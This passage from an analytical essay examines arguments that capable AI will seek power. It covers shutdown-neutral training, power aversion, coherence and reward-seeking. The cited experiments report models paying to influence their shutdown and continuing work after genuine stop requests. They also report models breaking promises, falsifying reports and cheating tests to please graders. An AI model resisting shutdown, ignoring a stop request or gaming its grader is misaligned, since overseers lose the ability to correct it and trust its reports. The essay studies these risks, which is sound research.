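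The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point in Quanta Magazine. If you ask someone for a cup of coffee, they don't accumulate all the world's resources to make sure nothing stops them. They will still get past ordinary obstacles, perhaps by going to another café when the first is closed. The person wants the coffee in the behavioural sense, but only within limits. An AI might lack the other goals that limit people's wants, but that doesn't follow from the behavioural definition.

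Levinstein and Rushing don't think this is enough to dismiss the danger. An AI might see people as a threat to its survival, or need large amounts of a material that people also need. They personally estimate a 25 percent chance that an advanced system would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence, but that number doesn't come from their argument.

### Verdict for systems that want only in how they behave

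- Goal Realization holds for the means of overcoming obstacles. Staying in operation and having alternatives ready help a system reach almost any target that takes time. Control over large resources helps with some targets and not with others.
- Goal Pursuit holds within a task, nearly by definition, for whatever means the system needs to get past the obstacles it usually meets. Extending it to resisting people takes an added premise, that the system treats their interventions as obstacles and not as instructions. Experiments show that current models sometimes do this, and that clear instructions often prevent it.
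- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit doesn't follow. It needs a target that people can't change in time, whose pursuit favours taking control from them, and a system that gives too little weight to what they would lose. The ability to carry out long tasks doesn't guarantee any of these.

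## Agents with short-term, incomplete or constrained goals

People have goals with deadlines. They often can't rank two options, and they refuse to do certain things even to get what they want. None of this means that they lack goals, and a highly capable AI system could have goals of the same kinds. Such systems are possible counterexamples to the claim that arguments for AI catastrophe hold under every reasonable definition of "goal" and "optimizer".

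### Goals with a deadline

Suppose an agent gains 1 unit toward its goal at every step. It could instead spend 10 steps gathering resources, gaining nothing, and then gain 2 units a step. If N steps remain, working steadily gains N units and gathering resources first gains 2(N − 10), so gathering resources first is better only if more than 20 steps remain. With 15 steps left, the agent gains 15 units by working steadily and only 10 by gathering resources first.

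An agent with an endless future may still not invest if it cares less about later rewards. With a discount factor of γ, working steadily is worth 1/(1 − γ) and investing first is worth 2γ<sup>10</sup>/(1 − γ). Investing is better only if γ<sup>10</sup> is more than 1/2, so γ must exceed about 0.933. Working is worth 10 and investing about 7 when γ is 0.9, compared with 20 and about 24 when γ is 0.95.

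Grace gives the example of someone playing timed chess who wants above all to win that game. This player has no reason to take time to gather resources that would only improve their chess later. Grace concludes that an agent needs long-term goals to have a reason to alter the world drastically, and doubts that companies have much incentive to train such goals into AI systems. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead. Grace thinks it is unclear whether training on short tasks would produce long-term goals anyway.

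Deadlines offer less protection as systems become more capable. If gathering resources takes k steps and multiplies the agent's output per step by m, gathering them is better whenever more than km/(m − 1) steps remain. An agent that needs only one step to make itself ten times as productive should do so even if it has only two steps left. Software that can rent a thousand computers in a minute could therefore benefit from doing so even if its task ends the same afternoon.

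Deadlines also do little to stop an agent from resisting shutdown. Suppose the agent with 15 steps left learns that people will switch it off after 5. It earns 5 units if it lets them, but 12 if it can disable the switch in 3 steps and use the rest to earn more. So it has a reason to resist, even though it cares about nothing beyond step 15.

A deadline removes the motive for lasting control. An agent that cares only about the next hour gains nothing from a takeover that takes a week, and even a quick takeover would be useful to it only for the rest of the hour. It might cause permanent damage, but it would be unlikely to gain permanent control over humanity by accident. The danger is greater if people run many short-lived agents in sequence and each continues the last one's plans, because the whole series might then pursue a long-term goal.

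### Agents that don't care when they shut down

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run. A trajectory is, roughly, one possible life of the agent, ending when it shuts down. Under Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

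Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. Lacking a preference is different from liking two things equally. Thornley imagines someone who sometimes chooses pistachio ice cream and sometimes mint. If this person liked the two equally and preferred mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, they would always choose mint with chips over pistachio. But someone can prefer mint with chips to plain mint and still have no preference between either of them and pistachio. No single scale of utilities can represent this, so the person's preferences are incomplete. A POST agent is an extreme case, because it would not prefer a longer life to a shorter one however much the longer life were improved.

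This stops the agent from giving up resources to avoid shutdown. Suppose an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours on it. You would not give the owner a dollar to make pistachio more likely. In the same way, an agent with no preference between a short life and a long one should not give up resources to make the long one more likely.

Thornley's main example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. It knows that people want to switch it off, and resisting would cost it one paperclip:

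| Choice | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A POST agent compares its options separately for each length of life. Whether it shuts down early or late, allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting, so it allows shutdown. Thornley calls this property neutrality. The agent allows shutdown even though nobody would want it to have this goal, which is why Thornley recommends the method as a safeguard in case other training fails.

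Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference about its length of life would always allow shutdown, rather than choose at random between allowing and resisting it. His reason is that such an agent never treats the time of its shutdown as certain. Both choices leave some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, so the agent can compare them as in the table.

### Why incomplete preferences need not be exploitable

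A common argument is that capable agents will get rid of incomplete preferences because these make them exploitable. Suppose you have mint ice cream with chocolate chips, and a trader offers you pistachio for it. You have no preference between the two, so you might accept. The trader then offers you plain mint for the pistachio, and you might accept again. You would then have plain mint, although you could have kept the chocolate chips.

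In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), Thornley argues that the theorems people cite don't show that every agent that fails to maximize expected utility will end up worse off by its own standards. An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by never choosing something it likes less than an option it turned down earlier. Under this rule, you could still trade the mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, but you would then refuse to trade the pistachio for plain mint. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves more generally that an agent with incomplete preferences can plan ahead so that it never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have had.

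Some philosophers object that it is irrational for an agent to let its choices depend on options it has turned down. Thornley replies that engineers only need it to be possible for an agent to make a plan and stick to it. This is a good reply to the claim that capable agents must become expected utility maximizers. But it doesn't show that real agents will follow such a rule, because that depends on how people train them.

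### What neutral agents would still do

A neutral agent can still seek resources. Suppose it can earn its user $1 today, or nothing today and $3 tomorrow if it is still running. The first choice earns more if the agent is shut down after today, and the second earns more if it runs through tomorrow, so neutrality alone doesn't determine which it picks. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent adds up how well each choice does for each length of time it might run, ignoring how likely each length is. If the agent values every dollar equally, the first choice scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it gives up $1 today for the chance to earn $3 tomorrow.

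Ignoring these probabilities can make the agent reckless. In another example, it can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Stealing raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1 percent to 99 percent. The agent steals because stealing earns one more dollar whether or not it is shut down early, even though the expected total is about $3 for stealing and $100 for honest work. Thornley answers that people can switch the agent off and retrain it to care about the law.

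Neutrality also doesn't guarantee that people will keep a working off switch. The paperclip agent might build a factory on top of the switch because that is the most convenient site. Thornley suggests providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. But an agent that took over most of a country's industry to make more paperclips could block many of them at once. Neutrality removes one reason for such an agent to disempower people, but its goal of making more paperclips could still give it another.

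### Training agents to be neutral

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way of training agents to satisfy POST. The agent faces the same situation many times and can't remember how long it chose to run before. Each time it repeats a length, it gets less reward for it. Its best policy is therefore to choose between the lengths at random, and then do as well as it can in that time.

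The researchers later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their results for language models. The October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports new experiments with larger models and randomized order. The researchers asked each model to choose when it would shut down and how good a piece of work to deliver. They scored neutrality about shutdown time from 0, for always choosing the same time, to 1, for choosing each of two times equally often. Models with ordinary fine-tuning scored between 0.02 and 0.06. Models trained for neutrality scored between 0.65 and 0.88, and almost always chose the better work for whichever shutdown time they picked.

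A harder test asked whether the models would pay to influence when they shut down, which the training had not covered. In one example, a model is summarizing a legal case. It has a 65 percent chance of shutting down early, with a summary that scores 3, and a 35 percent chance of shutting down late, with one that scores 9. It can write a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75 percent, but doing so lowers both scores by 2. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a maximizer would write it and a neutral agent would not. The researchers also ran a version in which influencing the shutdown raised the expected score by only a small amount. The table gives the share of answers that paid to influence the shutdown:

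| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, neutrality training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, neutrality training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The training helped every model, but on the main test all four still paid in about two-thirds or more of their answers. The training did more than add randomness. The trained models still influenced the shutdown in at least 95 percent of answers when doing so improved the score for at least one length without lowering it for the other. On the small-gain test, two of the models fell below 50 percent, which random choice alone would not explain.

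These results leave a gap in Thornley's argument, because he expects competent agents that satisfy POST to refuse to give anything up to change their length of life. The models learned to choose between lengths largely at random, but they still gave something up to change the odds. More training on choices that involve chance might fix this. The models were also answering questions about imaginary shutdowns, and their answers are weak evidence of what an agent would do if someone tried to switch it off.

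### Refusing to seize power

An agent might also care about its actions, not just their results. Tarsney's strongest result, that every agent chooses a position from which it can do more in every direction, holds only for agents that care solely about results. An agent that is averse to seizing power may turn down such a position, so power is no longer an absolutely convergent goal.

Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as to be averse to it. These attitudes cancel out on average, and the usefulness of power still makes agents more likely to seek it. Suppose an agent's results are worth 0.6 if it seizes power and 0.5 if it doesn't. Its attitude to seizing power changes the 0.6 by an amount between −0.5 and 0.5, with every amount in that range equally likely. The agent seizes power if this amount is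 above −0.1, which happens 60 percent of the time.

This reply is sound for an agent we know nothing about, but developers know something about the systems they train. If training shifts the range to between −0.8 and 0.2, the agent in the example seizes power only 30 percent of the time. But trained aversion can fail when the agent has more to gain. If seizing power would raise the value of the results from 0.5 to 0.9, the same agent would seize it 60 percent of the time.

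A strict rule against seizing power would hold whatever the stakes, but the agent would have to recognize which actions break it. Thornley points out that which actions count depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent is resisting shutdown if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by doing good work. The agent would also need to know how to treat actions with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the rule, since it could hardly do anything if it refused them all.

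Agents may not need a general aversion to power if they respond well to requests. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog wants to eat it, but would rather drop it once Thorstad asks. An AI system could likewise prefer to keep running unless someone asked it to stop. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that continuing would lead to disaster, which gives an agent that cares about avoiding disaster a reason to shut down, as in the off-switch game. Thorstad concludes that defenders of the argument must assume that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them.

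*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably current models stop when asked. Each test inserted a request to stop into a recording of an agent at work and let the model check whether the request came from its authorized operator. Across seven models and 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 percent on recorded sessions with real developers. On the command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 11.7 percent of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 always complied.

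In a smaller set of tests where the agents could not check who had sent a request, Fable 5's failure rate on the command-line tasks rose from 0 to 23 percent, and Qwen's rose to 47.5 percent. Ignoring an unverified request can be the right decision, since an attacker could have written it. When the researchers hid fake requests in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in only 1.

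Some models kept working after confirming that a request to stop was genuine. A few wrote that they wanted to finish or submit their work. After a budget warning that included an instruction to stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Still, failure rates were low, which is evidence that training can make models give way to people most of the time. None of the tests let a model gain much by refusing, so they can't show whether this would hold when the stakes were high.

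### Whether a rational agent has to keep its goals

Bostrom and Omohundro expect agents to protect their final goals from change, because an agent that wants paperclips would probably make fewer of them if its goal changed.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality, and an agent that abandons a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because it no longer has that goal.

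Suppose a runner wants to finish a marathon and trains for it on Monday. On Tuesday she loses interest, and on Wednesday she stays at home. She never failed to do what the marathon required while she still wanted to finish it. Her change of mind might be unwise, but that is a question about which goals she should have.

The argument is weaker when an agent can foresee the change. Suppose someone offers the runner a pill on Monday that will make her lose interest in running by Tuesday. When she decides whether to take it, she still wants to finish the marathon, and the pill would make that less likely. Refusing it is therefore a means to her goal, just as training is. An AI system that learns its developers will retrain it tomorrow is in a similar position. Gallow's result that random desires favour keeping one's desires also concerns a choice made in advance.

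If we say that a runner who willingly takes the pill has already given up her goal, we make it true by definition that nobody acts against a goal by abandoning it. Similarly, Häggström's paperclip maximizer could never change its final goal, because any change would show that it had had a different one. The timing argument is therefore a good objection to the idea that rational agents can't simply change their minds, but a weaker reason to expect them to accept retraining.

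If an agent lets its goals change, it has less reason to gather resources for its current ones. Suppose the agent in the horizon example has a 90 percent chance of keeping its goal at each step, and stops working toward that goal once it changes. This has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9, which is below the threshold of 0.933, so the agent does better by working steadily than by investing. Tarsney's results don't cover this case, because they assume the agent is certain its utilities will never change.

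### Whether restricted agents would be useful, or stay restricted

One reply to all these cases is that restricted agents would be less useful, so companies would build unrestricted ones. Thorstad makes part of this case against neutral agents, although he is a critic of the argument for catastrophe. Suppose a game lasts two steps, and an agent can extend it by three steps to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent learns to extend the game every time, while a neutral one does so only half the time. Adding more coins to the longer game increases the loss without limit.

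In such games, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* found that neutral agents were 11 or 17 percent more useful than ordinary agents, depending on the training method. But this doesn't answer Thorstad, because the researchers measured how well an agent did for the length of game it chose, not the total coins it collected. Thornley's better answer is that in realistic settings a neutral agent behaves as though it can't affect when it shuts down. It can still make long-term investments and avoid accidents. A litter-collecting robot would wait for traffic before crossing a road, because being hit by a car isn't the same as receiving a signal to shut down.

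Users often value restrictions, too. Grace observes that employers often prefer employees who predictably follow rules to ones who try to help the company succeed in unforeseen ways. A company might want an agent that never breaks into other people's computers, even if it sometimes takes longer to finish its work. The pressure to remove a restriction is greatest when the user gains from removing it and other people bear the risk.

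Another worry is that restricted agents would build unrestricted ones. Thornley replies that an agent can easily copy itself, and its copies would be neutral too. Building a capable agent that was not neutral would probably require training, and the first agent would then face the problem of getting the new one to do what it wanted. This reply is less reassuring about agents whose job is to train other AI systems. In a discussion of the experiments, one of the researchers conceded that POST alone gives no guarantee here, because neutral agents would create other agents whenever this looked useful enough for every possible lifespan. But they wouldn't give up anything extra to hide it, so people would have a good chance of noticing.

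An agent might also remove its own restrictions. Thornley admits that a neutral agent can have a reason to build a robot beforehand to resist shutdown on its behalf if events turn out well, but he expects the drawbacks of such schemes to prevent most of them. An agent with a strict rule against seizing power has no general reason to remove the rule, since removing it in order to seize power would break its spirit, if not its wording. Restricted agents therefore need not become unrestricted, but both replies depend on the restriction covering the actions that would undo it.

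### Verdict for agents with short-term, incomplete or constrained goals

- Goal Realization holds in part. Resources help with a short-term goal only if they pay off before the deadline. They also help a neutral agent, but a longer life doesn't count as an improvement for it. A constraint doesn't make power any less useful for the agent's other goals, and keeping a goal usually makes achieving it more likely.
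- Goal Pursuit fails for some of the standard means. Agents with short horizons don't make slow investments, neutral agents don't pay to avoid shutdown, and agents with a strong enough aversion to seizing power don't seize it. They may all still pursue means that are quick, cheap and permitted.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit doesn't follow, and a highly capable agent of one of these kinds could have goals without seeking permanent control over people. Such an agent would refute the robustness claim if people could plausibly build it. Current models usually stop when asked, but training has not yet made them reliably neutral about shutdown, and nobody has shown that their restraint would survive a real opportunity to take control.

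## Systems without a single objective, and whether training gives them one

An agent with a deadline, or with a rule against seizing power, still has a goal and pursues it within limits. Other systems may reliably bring about certain results without having any overall goal. If such systems can be highly capable, they are further counterexamples to the robustness claim. Defenders can then predict instead that training and competition will turn AI systems into the kind that seeks power, however else "goal" could be defined.

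### Pseudo-agents

Exact utility maximization takes more computation than any physical system can do. Grace concludes that every real thing with goals, including every person, is at best a pseudo-agent. Pseudo-agents range from thermostats to systems that nearly maximize utility.

Grace thinks many systems could make a desirable result much more likely while staying far from the maximizing end of this range. These "weak pseudo-agents" don't look for new ways to achieve the result or modify themselves to pursue it more consistently. One example is a robot that could keep a house tidy every day by following an enormous list of rules. For instance, if it is in the hallway, it moves north, and if it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises them to its waist.

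Suppose someone leaves a credit card and a catalogue of cleaning robots on the kitchen table. Buying a second robot would make the house tidier, so a robot that maximized tidiness would consider it. The rule-following robot puts the catalogue on a shelf. It tends to produce a tidy house in the situations its rules cover, but it doesn't compare all possible actions by how tidy they would leave the house, so it wouldn't guard its off switch unless a rule happened to make it. Grace also sees no pressure on it to become more coherent, because none of its rules lead it to think about its own design.

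Grace imagines a whole economy of such systems. They plan and forecast as they try to make Walmart profitable or help the Democratic Party win an election. But they don't invent technology to manipulate everyone's brains, because their designers didn't give them that sort of behaviour.

A pseudo-agent can still be dangerous. People don't maximize utility, yet they have driven other species to extinction and fought wars over land. Grace agrees that people are close enough to maximizers to be alarming. Weak pseudo-agents are therefore the counterexamples that matter, and it is unclear how capable they can be.

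### Learned drives and played characters

The tidying robot is an extreme case, because people wrote all its rules. Two other accounts describe how a trained system could lack a single objective.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner proposed in 2022, treats a trained system as a collection of learned drives, or shards. Each drive grows out of what training rewarded in certain situations and mainly influences decisions in similar ones. A coding agent might have a drive to make failing tests pass, a drive to explain things clearly and a drive to avoid deleting other people's files. The drive to pass tests would be strong while a test was failing and nearly absent while the agent answered a question about cooking.

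If this is right, a system will seek power when its situation activates a drive that power would serve, unless other active drives outweigh it. The coding agent might take extra computing time during a slow calculation but not seek it at other times. Having several drives doesn't guarantee safety, though. Money and influence would serve many drives, so even conflicting drives could all push the system to acquire them. But a strong drive against deceiving people would count against any plan that required deception, including plans to gain power.

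Another account is that language models learn to play characters from human writing. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that prompts can make a model act as different characters, some more goal-directed than others. Further training usually makes a helpful assistant the default, but an unusual situation might bring out a ruthless executive or a rebellious robot. On this account, a model seeks power when the character it is playing would, even if power wouldn't help with its task. If it is playing an honest assistant, it may also turn down power that would help.

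Researchers could test these accounts against the idea that a model is close to a maximizer. They could vary how useful power is for a task while keeping the setting the same, then change the setting while keeping power equally useful. A maximizer should respond mainly to how useful power is, while a model playing a character should respond more to the kind of story it seems to be in. The difference would shrink if long training made one ambitious character the default everywhere, because the model would then behave much like an agent with a lasting goal.

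### The reply that hard goals need new methods

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that most of the gaps Grace describes are either filled by earlier work or disappear in a slightly different version of the argument. In their version, which doesn't mention utility maximization, a system is goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved. They apply this definition to combinations of people and machines as well as to machines alone.

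Jenner and Treutlein, like Yudkowsky, think the danger depends on how hard the objective is to achieve. They accept that a system could drive a car without being dangerous. But a system that reliably achieves something humanity as a whole currently can't must, almost by definition, use new and strange methods. They expect most of these methods to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.

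They also expect people to keep setting harder objectives. Some objectives, such as preventing all diseases, are hard in themselves, and competition makes others harder. For example, an AI system that places advertisements very well might be enough to win an election, but only until the opposing party has one too.

This reply does exclude the tidying robot for hard objectives, because nobody can write rules for a method that nobody has found. But a new method need not involve new ways of influencing people. For example, a system could find a new drug by simulating a hundred million molecules. Jenner and Treutlein accept that safe ways of achieving hard objectives should exist, but they worry that nobody knows how to make a system choose them when the objective is hard enough. That claim is about the current state of AI research and could stop being true.

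### From a claim about definitions to a prediction

Unlike the robustness claim, the fallback prediction that development favours power-seeking systems depends on facts about training methods, markets and competition. The supposed pressures toward dangerous systems are the disadvantages of incoherence, demand for autonomous systems and reinforcement learning on long tasks.

#### The cost of incoherence

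Suppose an assistant program is arranging a gym membership for its owner. It agrees to a basic membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes. Finally, it accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 a week and gets nothing beyond what the $5 membership offered.

Grace used this example in a 2021 post for AI Impacts to answer Shah, who had shown that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if its internal preferences are actually for its owner to have money and for a better membership, and it weighs these inconsistently, it has a reason to change, however well an observer can explain its behaviour. Grace compares this to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit and talk, while the other can't agree whether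 to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second couple will probably drive off once they agree.

Grace describes three ways in which incoherence could create pressure to change:

- The system may notice that it is wasting money or effort and revise its own preferences.
- Its designers, or a training process that rewards success, may make it more coherent.
- Coherent systems may outcompete incoherent ones.

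Grace expects a system that becomes more coherent to stay much the same, but to have less internal conflict and so be more effective. For example, if a program would trade anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on trading 12 than to develop an unrelated goal, such as riding a dolphin.

In the discussion that followed AI Impacts' post, Shah agreed with much of this, including that coherence can make a weakly goal-directed system strongly goal-directed but can't give goals to a system that has none. Neither Shah nor AI Impacts knows how strong the effect is. Ngo had a deeper objection, that nobody knows what it means for a real system to be a coherent utility maximizer. Ngo compared utility to the "health points" of computer game characters, who die when their points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die of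 too much damage, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress.

Attempts to become coherent can also fail. In the 2022 essay, Grace imagines a creature that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value oranges and pears equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas as much as oranges and oranges as much as pears, and prefers pears to apples. Grace guesses that such attempts succeed more often than they fail, but doesn't know.

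In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales examines a related argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximized expected utility, because it will avoid being exploited and avoiding exploitation requires acting that way. Bales concludes that the argument fails, although the way it fails is informative about how to model advanced systems. Any argument of this kind faces the difficulty that a system loses money only to traders it meets. If nobody offers the creature a series of fruit trades, it loses nothing through its circular preferences. A system can also protect itself, as agents with incomplete preferences can, by remembering what it has already turned down.

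Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture haven't made people coherent, which is a reason to doubt that the pressure toward coherence is strong. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because training can change a model far faster than evolution changes a species.

#### Demand for autonomy

A user can give a goal-directed system an objective and leave it to work out the steps. A system without goals might be able to do almost the same mental work, but a person would have to decide what to ask it at each stage. Grace accepts that goal-directed systems are valuable for this reason, and that a weak pseudo-agent is less useful in this respect than a maximizer.

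But if maximizers tend to cause terrible side effects whenever their goals are slightly wrong, they will also cause smaller problems for the people who use them. Grace therefore expects the most profitable systems to fall short of maximization, doing much of what users want without causing them too much trouble. These systems may still have more autonomy than is good for society, because people other than their users bear some of the harm.

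Jenner and Treutlein answer that people could pass a dangerous threshold without realizing it. Methods of controlling AI might work well on weaker systems and then fail suddenly, or the harm might build up too slowly for anyone to notice. One reader of their reply objected that the threshold moves, because people gain experience controlling AI and can use some AI systems to watch others. The market's preference for manageable systems therefore offers some protection against harms that users can see, but little against a failure that first appears when a system is already too powerful to stop.

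#### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Training that rewards only the final result of a long task favours systems that keep track of what they are trying to achieve and recover from mistakes. This is close to Soares's argument that long tasks require wanting. It also makes the tidying robot a poor model of current agents.

But training can reward consistency only in the situations it includes. An agent could pursue the same result throughout a month-long software project and still have no settled preferences about anything outside software. To support the fallback, training would have to combine the habits a system learns on many tasks into one objective, or produce at least one drive that is active in nearly all situations.

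### An unknown force and an unknown bar

Even if all these pressures are real, they have limited strength. Grace points out that the argument leaves out how fast the pressures would make a given system more like a maximizer, and how much like a maximizer a system has to be to cause a disaster.

Suppose we could score systems from 0 for a rock to 100 for a perfect maximizer, and that today's agents score 30. If the pressures add 2 points a year and a disaster requires a score of 90, people have 30 years to prepare. If they add 10 points a year and a disaster requires a score of 50, people have two years. The claim that training pushes AI systems toward maximization is true in both cases. No such scale exists, and Grace doubts that a single dimension could capture everything people mean by being more of an agent. Experiments can still show whether systems are moving toward maximization.

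### Whether language models have consistent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that language models have something like a utility function. The researchers put together 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one each model preferred, asking several times in each order. They used the answers to estimate a utility for each outcome.

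If a model tossed a coin for each pair, about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like the one with the fruit. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 percent. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 percent of the time. In short scenarios where one situation could lead to another, more capable models also tended to value the earlier situation according to where it was likely to lead, as an agent would value something as a means.

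More capable models more strongly disliked outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. Models moderately liked outcomes that would give an AI other kinds of power, regardless of their capability. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that the models would resist such a change.

This is good evidence that larger models give more consistent answers, but weaker evidence that they have one objective. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so they couldn't say that they had no preference, and a questionnaire about imaginary outcomes doesn't show what a model will do when given real tasks. A person can rank 500 outcomes consistently while caring about many different things. The most interesting result for the argument about catastrophe is that as the models came to look more like utility maximizers,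 they expressed a stronger preference against taking power by force. So even if training does produce maximizers, their utilities may not favor taking over.

### How models fail on long tasks

A model with consistent preferences might still fail to act on them consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models go wrong by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They divide a model's error into two parts:

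error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has an average squared error of 100, all from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

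The researchers tested models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question or software repair, so task difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the wrong answers look plausible, whatever model produces it.

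The effect of size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family of models, larger models' errors were less erratic on easy questions and somewhat more erratic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

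Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This would help Grace's side, but their measure of incoherence can't support so strong an inference. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a superb model with tiny random errors would count as highly incoherent, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. A superintelligence could be erratic in this sense and still take control of the world. A member of the research team replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes, which would need different remedies.

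There are also reasons to expect variance to fall. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. An agent in the real world often can't undo an action and try again, but it can check its plans before it acts. Agents now complete much longer tasks than the models in this study could, so they must have ways to keep errors from accumulating.

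Hägele and colleagues believe that the tasks they used had the right training targets. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, this mistake will come to account for most of the remaining error as models become more capable. A very capable model would then consistently do the wrong thing.

### Learning to please the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied one way this could happen. A model might learn to aim for the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its work, instead of what its developers intended. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can distinguish this model from one with the intended aim by watching them, and further training won't correct it.

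The researchers separated them by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader liked one style of programming and users liked the opposite style. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader likes, the model is seeking reward. Documents about the grader alone would not have worked, because the model might have assumed that users liked the same style.

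To check the method, they applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. It usually identified the right target. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tests.

They then examined four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders, or either of them against European law, the results changed much less between versions. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, although the increase was small or uncertain on some tests.

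Another test, on honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
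|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would reward, and a test about falsifying reports showed the same pattern. Training that encouraged cheating had a similar effect on another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. After it learned to cheat on software tests, its average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

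In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The difference might come from the amount or kind of training, so reinforcement learning may not always produce reward-seeking.

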